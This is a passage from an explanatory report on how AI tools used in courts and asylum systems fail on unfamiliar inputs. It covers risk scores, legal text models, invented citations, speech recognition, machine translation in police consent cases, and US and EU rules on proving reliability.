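A run of complaints should also trigger a check, although a lack of complaints proves little. Spulak mentions a pilot in which a court's tool kept translating "court" as various kinds of sports court. This confused the public, and the staff could not see why because they did not speak the language. According to California Rural Legal Assistance, staff who used the California app had reported that it did worse with nonstandard Spanish, picked up other people's voices and handled some languages better than others. The office can use each of those reports to choose a group of exchanges to sample. It should keep these samples separate from the random monthly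 one, since letters that drew complaints can show what went wrong but not how often it happens.

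## Shift in risk scores, legal text tools and speech transcription

Courts also use software to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, to sort or summarize legal text, and to transcribe speech. These tools can fail on unfamiliar inputs too, but correct answers are sometimes easier to get than they are for translation. A court finds out whether a defendant came back without paying anyone to check, whereas someone has to listen to a recording again to check a transcript. This largely determines which method suits each tool:

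| Tool | Where correct answers come from | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial risk score | Court records, but only for released defendants | Compare scores with local outcomes |
| Legal text classifier | Later rulings, or clerks' own filing | Test on the most recent cases |
| Language model that cites cases | Case-law databases | Look up every citation, then read the case |
| Speech recognizer | The recording | Transcribe a random sample by hand, by accent and setting |

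### Risk scores from another place or time

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. A recidivism score estimates how likely a person is to reoffend after a conviction. Developers search past cases for facts that often preceded a bad outcome and assign points to them. According to the American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, many pretrial tools have only five to ten items, and most items in the three most common US tools describe things that can't change, such as past convictions. Because these tools are cheap to use, agencies often buy ready-made ones designed for use elsewhere.

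The simplest problem is a different base rate, the share of all defendants who miss court. In a made-up example, 20% of defendants miss court in the county where the score was developed, but only 10% do in the county that buys it. Of every 100 people with a score of 40% in the first county, 40 miss court and 60 return. Proportionally, the second county has half as many defendants who miss court (10/20) and 1.125 times as many who return (90/80). The 40 who miss court therefore become 20 and the 60 who return become 67.5, so people with the same score in the second county have a risk of 20/87.5, or about 23%.

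In general, if p is the original score and π_S and π_T are the old and new base rates, the corrected score is

p′ = p · (π_T/π_S) / [p · (π_T/π_S) + (1 − p) · (1 − π_T)/(1 − π_S)].

This is the correction for label shift. It assumes that people who miss court have the same mix of characteristics in both counties, and that people who return do too.

The correction changes everyone's score but not the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same and can't show whether 40% should be 23%. In *The Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2018) tested one of the three common tools on Kentucky defendants and reported AUROCs of about 0.65. That is better than chance, but a court would also need to know how many people with each score missed court.

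A county with no outcomes yet can estimate its base rate from the scores, using a method that Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018. Suppose the tool flagged 60% of the people who missed court in the first county and 20% of those who returned. It therefore flagged 28% of all defendants there. If it flags 24% in the second county, the estimated base rate is

π_T = (0.24 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 10%.

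But this method fails if the same people start behaving differently. Suppose the first county begins sending text message reminders, and the share of defendants who miss court falls from 20% to 10%. The defendants' records haven't changed, so the tool still flags 28% of them, and the method still estimates a base rate of 20%.

Even a county that knows its new base rate can't rely on the correction after such a change. Some people with a score of 40% used to miss court because they forgot the date, and others because they couldn't get time off work. Reminders might cut the risk to 10% for the first group and leave it at 40% for the second. The correction would give both groups a score of about 23%. Features can also mean different things in different places. A "previous failure to appear" might include arriving an hour late in one county but not in another.

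### Bail reform and old data

*Danger Ahead*, a 2018 law review article by Koepke and Robinson, argued that bail reform causes this problem. States were adopting risk scores as part of reforms meant to jail fewer people before trial. The same reforms often added reminders, help with transportation and other support, which make people more likely to return to court. A score based on pre-reform data cannot reflect these benefits, so it produces what Koepke and Robinson called "zombie predictions", which overstate risk and may lead judges to detain people who would have come back.

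Later research supports two steps of this argument. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, found that a clearer summons form reduced missed court dates in New York City by 13%, and text messages by 21%. A tool that relies on past convictions would give a defendant the same score whether or not the court sent a text message. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, followed several groups of children born in different years. Models fitted to the older groups overestimated how likely the younger ones were to be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, whichever type of model or set of predictors the researchers used. The study covers arrests in general, not bail, but it shows that the link between a person's characteristics and risk can change within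 a generation.

One reply to Koepke and Robinson is that removing the score would not remove the problem, because judges learned from the same old cases. This is fair, but a judge can at least take a new reminder program into account. Another reply is that developers can refit the score to data from after the reform. This would work in time, but the court needs a score on the first day of the reform, before any such data exist.

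Refitting can also make a score less accurate, because courts find out whether people return only if they release them. Suppose 100 people have a score of 40%, and 40 of them would miss court if released. A judge detains the 50 who seem least likely to return, partly for reasons the score leaves out, such as having nowhere to live. Of the 50 released, 10 miss court, while 30 of those detained would have done so. The records show a rate of 20%, so the correct score appears to be twice as high as it should be. If the developer lowers it to 20% and the court then releases all 100 people under a reform, 40 of them will miss court.

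A reform can cause both this error and the opposite one, which Koepke and Robinson describe. New Jersey nearly abolished money bail in 2017. Its courts later reported that the share of released defendants who came to their court dates fell from 92.7% in 2014 to 89.4% in 2017. The released group now included people whom judges would previously have kept in jail, so the share may have fallen without individual defendants becoming riskier. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that scores from before a reform will be too high.

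Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly addressed the problem of missing outcomes by comparing judges. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' records show how some of the people strict judges detain would have behaved if released, but they provide no evidence about people whom every judge detains.

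A court can check a score directly for the defendants it releases. If 46 of 200 released defendants with a score of 40% miss court, the observed rate is 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 29%. That is enough to reject the 40% estimate for the people the court currently releases. The court should repeat the check whenever it changes whom it releases or how it supports them.

### Legal text tools tested by date, language and country

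If a developer randomly splits legal documents into training and test sets, both sets contain cases from the same months. A text classifier can then learn about a new statute from a ruling in the training set and be tested on another case involving that statute. In use, every new case is later than all the training cases, so training on earlier cases and testing on later ones is more realistic.

Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and Androutsopoulos introduced *MultiEURLEX* (2021), a collection of 65,000 EU laws in 23 languages. They trained models on older laws and had them assign subjects to newer ones. They found that a multilingual model trained further on laws in one language lost much of its ability to assign subjects to laws in the others. The laws are official translations of one another, so neither the subject matter nor the legal system differed between languages.

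In Ovcharov's 2026 study, models trained on Ukrainian rulings from 2008–2013 lost 11 to 27 points when tested on wartime rulings. The larger of two general models lost more points (27.2) than the smaller one (20.3). Two models first trained on a large collection of legal text lost only 11 to 12 points, but they started from lower scores and still scored lower on the wartime rulings than the smaller general model. Training first on Swiss court decisions raised scores by 3 to 10 points but left the drop about as large.

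Updating a model in chronological order worked best. Ovcharov trained the general models on the oldest rulings, then on those from 2014–2021, then on the wartime ones. This raised their scores on wartime rulings by 16.5 to 19 points and slightly improved their scores on the oldest rulings. Training in reverse order lowered their scores on wartime rulings by 12 to 14 points. The exact gains are uncertain because these results come from only one or two runs per model, but the advice to add new rulings regularly and train on the newest ones last is sensible.

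Part of the drop may be due to label shift. The smaller general model lost the most on dismissed claims, and Ovcharov attributes this to new grounds for dismissal under martial law. But dismissals also made up only about 22% of the oldest rulings, compared with a third of the wartime ones. A model trained on a smaller share of dismissals will predict too few of them even if the law stays the same. Applying the base-rate correction to the model's probabilities would show how much of the drop this explains.

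A simple method based on word counts scored far higher than any of these language models on rulings from the period it was trained on, with 86.5 for the oldest rulings. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* takes that result from earlier work, in which the same method lost 27.9 points on wartime rulings. That would leave it at about 59, still higher than any of the language models trained on the old rulings. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) compares the 27.9-point drop with a 12.1-point gap between the best and worst large models at predicting case outcomes, and concludes that time matters more than the choice of model. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different kinds of systems, but buyers still need to know how recent the test cases were before comparing vendors' scores.

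### Obscure cases and invented citations

Large language models also make more mistakes on cases that few people write about. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models factual questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as who wrote the opinion. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. The models did worse on trial court cases than on Supreme Court cases, and worse on rarely cited cases than on prominent ones. Among Supreme Court cases, they did worst on the oldest and the newest.

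Those models are now obsolete, and many current legal tools search a database before answering, so the percentages don't belong in a forecast. The pattern is more likely to have lasted, because there is still less text about an obscure trial court's rulings than about famous rulings. Searching a database doesn't remove every error. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. These products have also changed since the test.

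Legal text tools can also invent citations, but distribution shift need not be the cause. A model can invent a case even when asked an ordinary question about well-known law, because it produces text that looks like a citation whether or not the case exists. To separate this problem from distribution shift, a court could ask a tool the same questions about famous and obscure cases. If the tool gives false answers about 10% of the famous cases and 40% of the obscure ones, unfamiliarity may account for the extra 30 percentage points. The 10% error rate would remain even if the tool received only familiar questions.

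Citations are at least easy to check, because looking one up in a case-law database reliably shows whether the case exists. Asking a language model is not a reliable check. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* describes a South African case, *Mavundla v MEC*, in which lawyers cited nine cases to support their application. Only two of them existed, and the lawyers had cited one of those incorrectly. The judge entered one of the citations into ChatGPT, which answered, wrongly, that the case existed and was relevant. Someone must also read each cited case, because even a real one may not support the argument.

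UK tribunals have the same problem. According to Chambers' *Digital explainer when is AI use acceptable for legal matters*, the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, reported a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in 2025. To curb the practice, legal representatives must now sign a statement of truth on the claim form. The increase doesn't show that models became less accurate, since more lawyers may have been using them.

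### Speech recognition and the errors it passes on

The standard measure of a speech recognizer is the word error rate:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

If someone says "I did not sign the form" and the transcript reads "I did sign the form", one of six words is missing, so the error rate is 17%. As with BLEU, a harmless error such as an added "uh" counts just as much, so a court that samples transcripts should count critical errors separately.

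Speech recognizers have long made more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognizers have improved a lot since then, but an average across all speakers can still hide such gaps.

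Humyn Labs (2026), an AI data company with a commercial interest in the subject, tested 15 commercial speech recognizers on real conversations in 22 languages. The best system overall had a word error rate of 10.6% but ranked only third in Vietnamese, where the system ranked twelfth overall came first. The company also found large gaps in Venezuelan Spanish. A court should therefore choose a recognizer based on how accurately it transcribes the people who use that court.

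Training a recognizer on speech from the setting where it will be used can help. *У Британії розробили ШІ-інструмент для судових слухань*, an article on the Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA, relays a BBC report about a recognizer that University of Surrey researchers trained on legal documents and 139 hours of UK Supreme Court hearings. It apparently made up to 9% fewer errors than leading commercial tools. But these hearings consist mostly of experienced lawyers speaking to judges, so the result doesn't show how well the recognizer would handle a frightened witness with an unfamiliar accent.

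A model can transcribe speech accurately and still treat the speaker unfairly. Qazinform's *AI models rank English accents differently, raising fairness concerns* describes a University of Washington study of four models that process speech directly. The models transcribed accented English accurately, but in job interviews, presentations and language tests they rated Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower than American and British speakers who said the same things. If a court used one of these models to transcribe testimony and then comment on it, checking only the transcript would miss this kind of bias.

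Speech recognizers can also invent text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and these were more common in recordings with long pauses. Whisper generates its transcript piece by piece, so it can continue with plausible words when nobody is speaking. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the 1% figure may no longer apply. The link with pauses is still a good reason to test speech recognizers on recordings of people who pause often, as someone describing torture might.

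Translating a transcript can make a speech recognition error harder to notice. California's voice tool misrecognized an abbreviation, and the translation was a clear English sentence about an IUD. A reader of the original language might have noticed the odd word in the transcript, but the clerk saw only the translation.

An office can find out whether transcription or translation causes more errors by having a bilingual reviewer compare the recording with the transcript and the translation. In a made-up sample of 100 statements, 20 transcripts contain a mistake, and 12 of those lead to a critical error in the translation. The other 80 transcripts are correct, but the translator makes a critical error in 8 of them. Transcription mistakes therefore cause 12 of the 20 critical errors, so a better microphone might prevent more of them than a better translator would.

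### The assistant for judges in UK immigration tribunals

UK immigration tribunals now use AI to help judges prepare cases and write decisions. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, judges have official approval to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot and have received training on it. Copilot can outline a case, index and summarize the parties' evidence, build a timeline and list the disputed issues in a decision template. Judges must not use it for analysis, and they remain responsible for their decisions. They are under pressure to work faster, with a record 104,400 asylum appeals waiting, nearly twice as many as a year earlier.

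Official descriptions of the technology differ. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) told Eastern Eye that the tool focuses on transcribing decisions dictated by judges. The Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit describes pilots of a tool called Justice Transcribe that also covers evidence and arguments at hearings. Good results on dictation would be weak evidence of accuracy at hearings, because a judge dictating a decision speaks alone and probably in a quiet room, while a hearing may have several people speaking, some of them through an interpreter.

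Very little of the testing is public. In a written answer to Parliament, *Criminal Proceedings* (2026), a Ministry of Justice minister said that HMCTS had finished testing transcription in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber at the start of 2025 and that the work "evidenced strong accuracy". The Law Gazette reported that the government called early findings "encouraging" in its AI plan for the justice system. The Justice AI Unit lists less note-taking and faster preparation of decisions among the pilot's results. There seems to be no published word error rate for the tribunals, either overall or by accent, and no published count of mistakes in the summaries.

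More testing may follow. In April 2026 the government announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe could meet the accuracy standards for criminal court transcripts, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*. In October the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promised "robust testing" in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The statement also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026).

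Summaries are harder to verify than transcripts because the most serious error may be an omission. A judge can catch a wrong date in a timeline by comparing it with a document, but can notice that a summary omits a medical report only if they know the report is in the file. Eastern Eye reports that judges can also use AI to check a draft decision against summaries of the evidence and submissions, and to point out omissions. This check is unlikely to catch the missing medical report if the summary left it out.

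The tribunals could test for this with appeals they have already decided. A lawyer who has not seen the AI summary would list the facts that mattered in each file, and a second person would count how many appear in the summary. The sample should include files with translated statements, files with handwritten documents, and appeals involving countries that rarely come up. Norway's Immigration Appeals Board could use the same test. According to the EUAA, the EU's asylum agency, the board is trying out Copilot with up to 20 experienced case officers, who use it for tasks such as writing the background section of draft decisions.

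### A medical comparison

Hospitals face the same question when they buy a tool developed elsewhere. Lu and colleagues tested whether label-free methods could predict how accurately a model would rate breast density from mammograms at a new site. The model was right on 67% of images from the 33 institutions that supplied its source data, but on only 52% of images from an outside institution.

The label-free estimates for the outside institution were off by an average of 20.5 to 38.8 percentage points, depending on the method. The methods tended to overestimate accuracy, and an estimate 20.5 points too high would have put accuracy at about 72%, making the new site look better than the old ones. Temperature scaling reduced the errors to between 8.2 and 16.8 points, but it requires the model's logits, which Lu and colleagues expect most commercial products won't provide.

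The best method also depended on what had changed. Lu and colleagues trained other versions of the model on images from one type of scanner and tested them on three others. With temperature scaling, thresholded confidence was off by 3 to 6 points for the new scanners and by 10 to 16 points for the outside institution. The difference of confidences was the best method for the outside institution, with an error of 8.2 points, but it was off by 14.3 points for one of the scanners.

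If radiologists had labeled 100 randomly chosen images from the outside institution, the accuracy estimated from that sample would have been off by about 4 points on average, half the error of the best label-free method.

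## What courts and regulators accept as proof of reliability

A hundred labeled images or letters can show whether a tool works in a particular place, but US law rarely requires anyone to collect them. What someone has to prove depends on how they use the output. A prosecutor who relies on a machine-translated conversation must prove what the other person agreed to. A party that offers AI output at trial may have to meet the standard for expert evidence. Public bodies that serve people with limited English have duties under civil rights law.

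### Consent to a search through Google Translate

US police can search a car without a warrant if the driver consents. If the driver later disputes the consent, the prosecution must prove that it was voluntary. When the prosecution can't, and nothing else justified the search, the judge normally suppresses the evidence, which keeps it out of the trial. Some officers have asked for consent through Google Translate, so judges have had to decide whether a particular translation was good enough.

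In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), federal judge Carlos Murguia suppressed about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine that a Kansas trooper had found after asking a driver, in machine-translated Spanish, for permission to search the car. The trooper typed his questions on a laptop, and the driver read the translations on the screen. The trooper remembered typing "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", but nobody had a record of what he typed or what the screen showed.

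Google Translate turned "Can I search the car" into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* *Buscar* usually means "look for", and the software translated the question back as "Can I find the car". Two professional interpreters testified that the Spanish was a literal translation but not how a Spanish speaker would ask to search a car. The driver talked about going to look for something in front of the car and said he did not understand. Shortly afterward he said "Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes", but he may have been answering the literal question.

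The prosecution also argued that the trooper had acted in good faith. Courts sometimes admit evidence from an illegal search if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake, and the prosecution said this mistake was Google's. It added that an officer who doesn't speak Spanish can't check a live interpreter either. That is true, but a court can question an interpreter afterwards, and an interpreter can notice that someone is confused. Murguia accepted that an officer might reasonably use the software to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when the officer had more reliable options.

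Brann (2021), in *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza*, also found that the prosecution had not proved consent, but he did not suppress the evidence. A Pennsylvania officer had told a driver through the app that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" The app used the Spanish verb *registrar* for "search". The driver said "uh-huh" and nodded, and the officer found fentanyl. Brann held that the officer had probable cause to search the car without consent, partly because the driver had given him false identification.

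Brann rejected the consent more for lack of proof than for faults in the software. An FBI linguist had translated the Spanish parts of the recording, but the prosecution did not call her as a witness, so Brann would not presume that her translation was accurate. The prosecution also offered no evidence that *registrar* means "to search". Even if her transcript was right, the app had turned the officer's question into a statement that he liked to search the car, which is harder to refuse.

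The prosecution argued that Google Translate was reliable in general. The two had managed a reasonable conversation, although the app had said the driver's boyfriend "is a trailer" (he drove a truck) and that she planned to "mark" him (she meant "call"). Brann replied that the app "need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent". A low average error rate cannot show that a particular sentence was translated correctly.

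In *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Griffin, 2025), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a search in Kentucky. The trooper typed his questions and showed the driver the Spanish translations. The driver answered in English and nodded when asked for permission to search. Griffin accepted the trial court's finding that the two had talked at length without confusion. The driver offered screenshots in which Google Translate rendered "search" as the Spanish word for "register". Griffin called this concern hypothetical because nothing showed that the error had happened during the stop. He added that a driver asked for permission to "register" his vehicle would have looked confused.

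The Spanish word in the screenshots was presumably *registrar*, which means "to register" but is also an ordinary verb for searching a car or a suitcase. The app may therefore have chosen a better word in the Pennsylvania case than in the Kansas one, but the judge had no evidence of that, though a qualified interpreter could have explained it in a few minutes.

| | Cruz-Zamora (2018) | Ramirez-Mendoza (2021) | Ceja-Torres (2025) |
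|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the app's Spanish | None | Video, plus a transcript no linguist defended in court | None quoted in the opinion |
| Interpreters who testified | Two | None | None mentioned |
| Driver's response | "Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes", after confusion | "Uh-huh" and a nod | A nod |
| Consent proved? | No | No | Yes |
| Drugs suppressed? | Yes | **No**, because of probable cause | No |

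Missing evidence about the Spanish wording counted against the prosecution in the Pennsylvania case and against the driver in the Kentucky case. The outcomes differed partly because an appeals court overturns a trial court's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. The Kentucky ruling also relied on the trooper's experience that Spanish speakers were obviously confused when they did not understand a translation. But he could only know about the misunderstandings he had noticed, and a fluent translation with the wrong meaning may not confuse anyone, as the California logs show.

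None of these rulings binds other courts, since two came from trial judges and the Sixth Circuit chose not to publish its opinion as precedent. They also concern particular versions of Google Translate. The Kansas stop was in 2017 and the Pennsylvania one in 2020, and California Rural Legal Assistance notes that Google has since added its Gemini models to the product. The newer version may make fewer errors, but that would need separate evidence.

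All the drivers spoke Spanish, a high-resource language with many qualified interpreters. If a driver spoke Mam, it could be hard to find anyone to testify about the translation. The result might then depend on which side had the burden of proof. Under Brann's approach, the prosecution would fail to prove consent, while under Griffin's, the driver might have to show that the translation was wrong.

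Brann described a simpler solution, a consent form in the driver's language that the driver reads and signs. A translator can check the form once, and officers can then use it hundreds of times without predicting how software will translate a new sentence. Someone does have to check it, though. Brann cites a 2002 Tennessee ruling that found no consent because errors had made the form nonsensical. A form also doesn't help a driver who can't read.

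### Error rates and the people they describe

None of these judges considered a measured error rate, though federal law makes one relevant when an expert testifies. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to check whether an expert's method is reliable before admitting the testimony. A judge may consider the method's "known or potential" error rate, whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. The Court set no maximum error rate, and an expert can sometimes testify without giving an error rate at all.

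Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. One requirement is that the expert applied the method reliably to the facts of the case, which is the closest the rule comes to requiring a test under the conditions of use.

An accurate error rate can still mislead a judge. For example, an expert could truthfully report the court office's overall error rate of 3.2% in a case about a letter in Mam, even though the observed rate for Mam was 30%.

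Even if a tool's error rates stay the same, its flags can be right less often in use than in testing because the mix of cases is different. Suppose a program that checks identity documents catches 90% of forged documents and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. When the developer tests it on 500 forged and 500 genuine documents, it flags 450 forged documents and 10 genuine ones, so 98% of its flags are right. An asylum office then uses it on 1,000 documents, of which only 10 are forged. It flags 9 of those and about 20 genuine ones, so only 31% of its flags are right.

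Suppose the genuine documents come from a country whose passports were missing from the test, and the program wrongly flags 10% of them, or 99 documents. If it also flags 9 forged ones, only about 8% of its flags are right. The developer could still truthfully tell a judge that 98% of flags were right in testing. Before relying on that figure, a judge would need to know which documents the developer tested, where they came from and how many were forged.

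### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI tool, but it is less clear what applies when someone presents the output without an expert. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). In civil cases today, a party offering AI output usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

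The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to cover "machine-generated evidence" presented without an expert. Under the 2025 version, this evidence would have had to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same content would count as expert testimony coming from a person. A draft note suggested that judges ask whether the training data represented the population in the case, and whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances. Both questions concern distribution shift, although the note did not use the term.

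The committee revised the proposal after public comment. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the new draft, which refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general. The party offering the output would have to establish that it:

1. will help the judge or jury;
2. rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. comes from reliable principles and methods;
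4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

That party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof of the last three points only "in exceptional circumstances". The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

Commenters disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. Some argued that unbiased validation tests could show a system is reliable. Under the new draft, a good published test for each language would usually not be enough without an expert to explain it. This would help people challenge a bad tool, because they could question the expert, which they can't do with a test report. It would also make a good tool expensive to use. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports a concern that the rule would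 favor parties who can afford technical experts.

A few commenters questioned whether the rule is needed yet, saying they saw no current problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The rule is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided against recommending it for now and planned further study. According to Bellin's abstract, the proposal did not survive public comment. That is fair for the 2025 wording, but the committee was still working on the new draft. It heard from expert panels on October 15, and according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials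 as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The new draft may also not cover translation, because it defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a translation is not obviously any of these. The rule would apply only to evidence at trial, so it would not cover a conversation at a court counter or an asylum interview.

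### US rules on translation

Several other US rules and documents do address translation, but many are only advice. The table shows who has to follow each one.

| Rule or document | Binding? | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | **Yes**, for recipients of federal money, including state courts | No discrimination by national origin; no specific rule on machine translation |
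| Federal health rule (45 CFR Part 92) | **Yes**, for the health programs it covers | A qualified human translator must review important machine translations |
| Immigration court rule on foreign-language documents (8 CFR 1003.33) | **Yes**, for both sides | A signed statement that the translator is competent and the translation accurate |
| Justice Department settlements | **Yes**, but only for those who signed | A human translator, or no sole reliance on automatic translation |
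| National Center for State Courts guidance (2025) | No | Human review, and limits on use by language and setting |
| General Services Administration guide (December 2025) | No | No machine translation without qualified human review |
| US Commission on Civil Rights report (May 2026) | No | Human reviewers whenever anyone uses AI or machine translation |

The health rule has the clearest binding requirement. As California Rural Legal Assistance quotes it, the rule requires human review if a text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or access to services, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The rule does not apply to courts, though most court documents would meet at least one of these conditions. The requirement is also the same however well a tool performs, so a hospital must have a qualified person review a critical translation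 whether the tool makes serious errors in 2% of texts or 30%.

In immigration court, a translator must certify that a translation is accurate to the best of their abilities, but nobody has to provide an error rate. The rule would also do little for someone like Carlos, who dictated his answers into an app to fill in an English form, because it covers only foreign-language documents.

The Commission on Civil Rights investigates and advises but cannot enforce its recommendations. Its report recommends that, after translation, a qualified proofreader or people with a stake in the text check its accuracy and tone. This could catch wording that the public would misunderstand, but not every error that reads fluently.

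California's binding rules on generative AI direct court staff to verify its output and correct errors. Advocates want similar safeguards for translation tools. But a clerk who doesn't read Punjabi cannot verify a Punjabi translation, so such a rule would work only if it also required a qualified reviewer.

The National Center for State Courts' guidance goes furthest in treating languages separately. In it, Spulak advises courts to specify which languages a tool may handle and in which settings, and to find out which languages and dialects its developer trained it on. The guidance does not set a number of translations to test or an acceptable error rate. It also advises courts to obtain people's informed consent before using machine translation in person. This gives people a chance to ask for an interpreter, but no estimate of how likely an error is in their language.

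Spulak's summary of federal policy dates from spring 2025 and cites Justice Department advice from 2011 that strongly discouraged unreviewed machine translation, even with a disclaimer. But on March 1, 2025, President Trump made English the country's official language by executive order and revoked a 2000 order that had required agencies to plan services for people with limited English. The new order did not require agencies to stop offering services in other languages. In July 2025, the Justice Department issued a memorandum on carrying out the order, in which it encouraged agencies to consider AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to communicate.

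State courts that receive federal money still may not discriminate by national origin, because an executive order cannot repeal Title VI. In December 2025, however, the Justice Department removed provisions in its Title VI regulations covering practices that discriminate in effect but not by intent. This probably makes the federal government less likely to take action against a court with a poor translation tool, because few courts choose such a tool in order to discriminate. State law can still impose broader duties. California, for example, requires full and equal access to programs the state runs or funds.

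Federal advice on machine translation is inconsistent. The July 2025 memorandum encourages agencies to consider it, while the December guide for agencies that buy translation services advises against using it without human review. An agency could follow both by having qualified people correct machine drafts, but that would save less money than using the drafts uncorrected.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to regulating the reliability of the tool itself. It imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help judges research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case, and systems that help authorities examine asylum applications and the reliability of the evidence. The Act does not apply to the assistant used in UK immigration tribunals, because the UK has left the EU.

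A developer of a high-risk system must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must take into account the place and setting in which people will use the system. The developer must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions. The instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. An authority that controls the input data must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

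For the made-up court office, such instructions might include a forecast of failure, such as a warning that accuracy falls on handwritten letters and in Mam. However, the Act does not name languages as groups that developers must test separately, and it sets no maximum error rate. Developers of justice and asylum systems generally assess their own compliance, so an outside body need not repeat their tests before the system goes on sale.

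Many translation tools will probably be exempt from these duties. The Act exempts a system used for a listed purpose if it poses no significant risk and performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Its introductory text gives translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task, on the grounds that the output has very little influence on the later assessment. It also mentions sorting incoming documents into categories, as the court office's other tool does. A developer that relies on an exemption must document its reasons. The exemptions do not apply to systems that profile people, as many risk scores do.

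The reasoning about translation is weak when applied to asylum statements, as the Pashto case suggests. If an official judges credibility from a machine translation, the translation is part of the evidence. There is a good argument that such a tool poses a significant risk and does not qualify for the exemption. An app that an applicant uses on their own phone would still fall outside the high-risk rules, because the authority isn't using it.

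None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for justice and asylum in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the amendment sets the date at August 2, 2028 (both new dates are from *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.

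### Human review without a test

None of the US rules described here requires a court to test a translation tool separately in each language or to forecast where it will fail. The binding rules that address machine translation require a qualified person to produce or review the translation. The EU's duties could in practice require testing in each language, because data from Spanish letters do not represent letters in Mam. But these duties are not yet in force and apply only if the tool counts as high-risk.

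A legislator could reasonably prefer human review to testing the translation tool. If a qualified translator carefully checks every important text, the tool's failure rate matters less. A review requirement is also easy to enforce, since an inspector can ask who reviewed a document without understanding error rates.

This approach works only if reviewers are available and catch the errors. None of the rules requires an office to measure how many errors its reviewers miss. If a language has no qualified reviewer, a strict rule effectively bans machine translation of important texts. That protects people from wrong translations but may leave them with no translation. It also gives offices no reason to find out whether a tool works well enough for less important texts.
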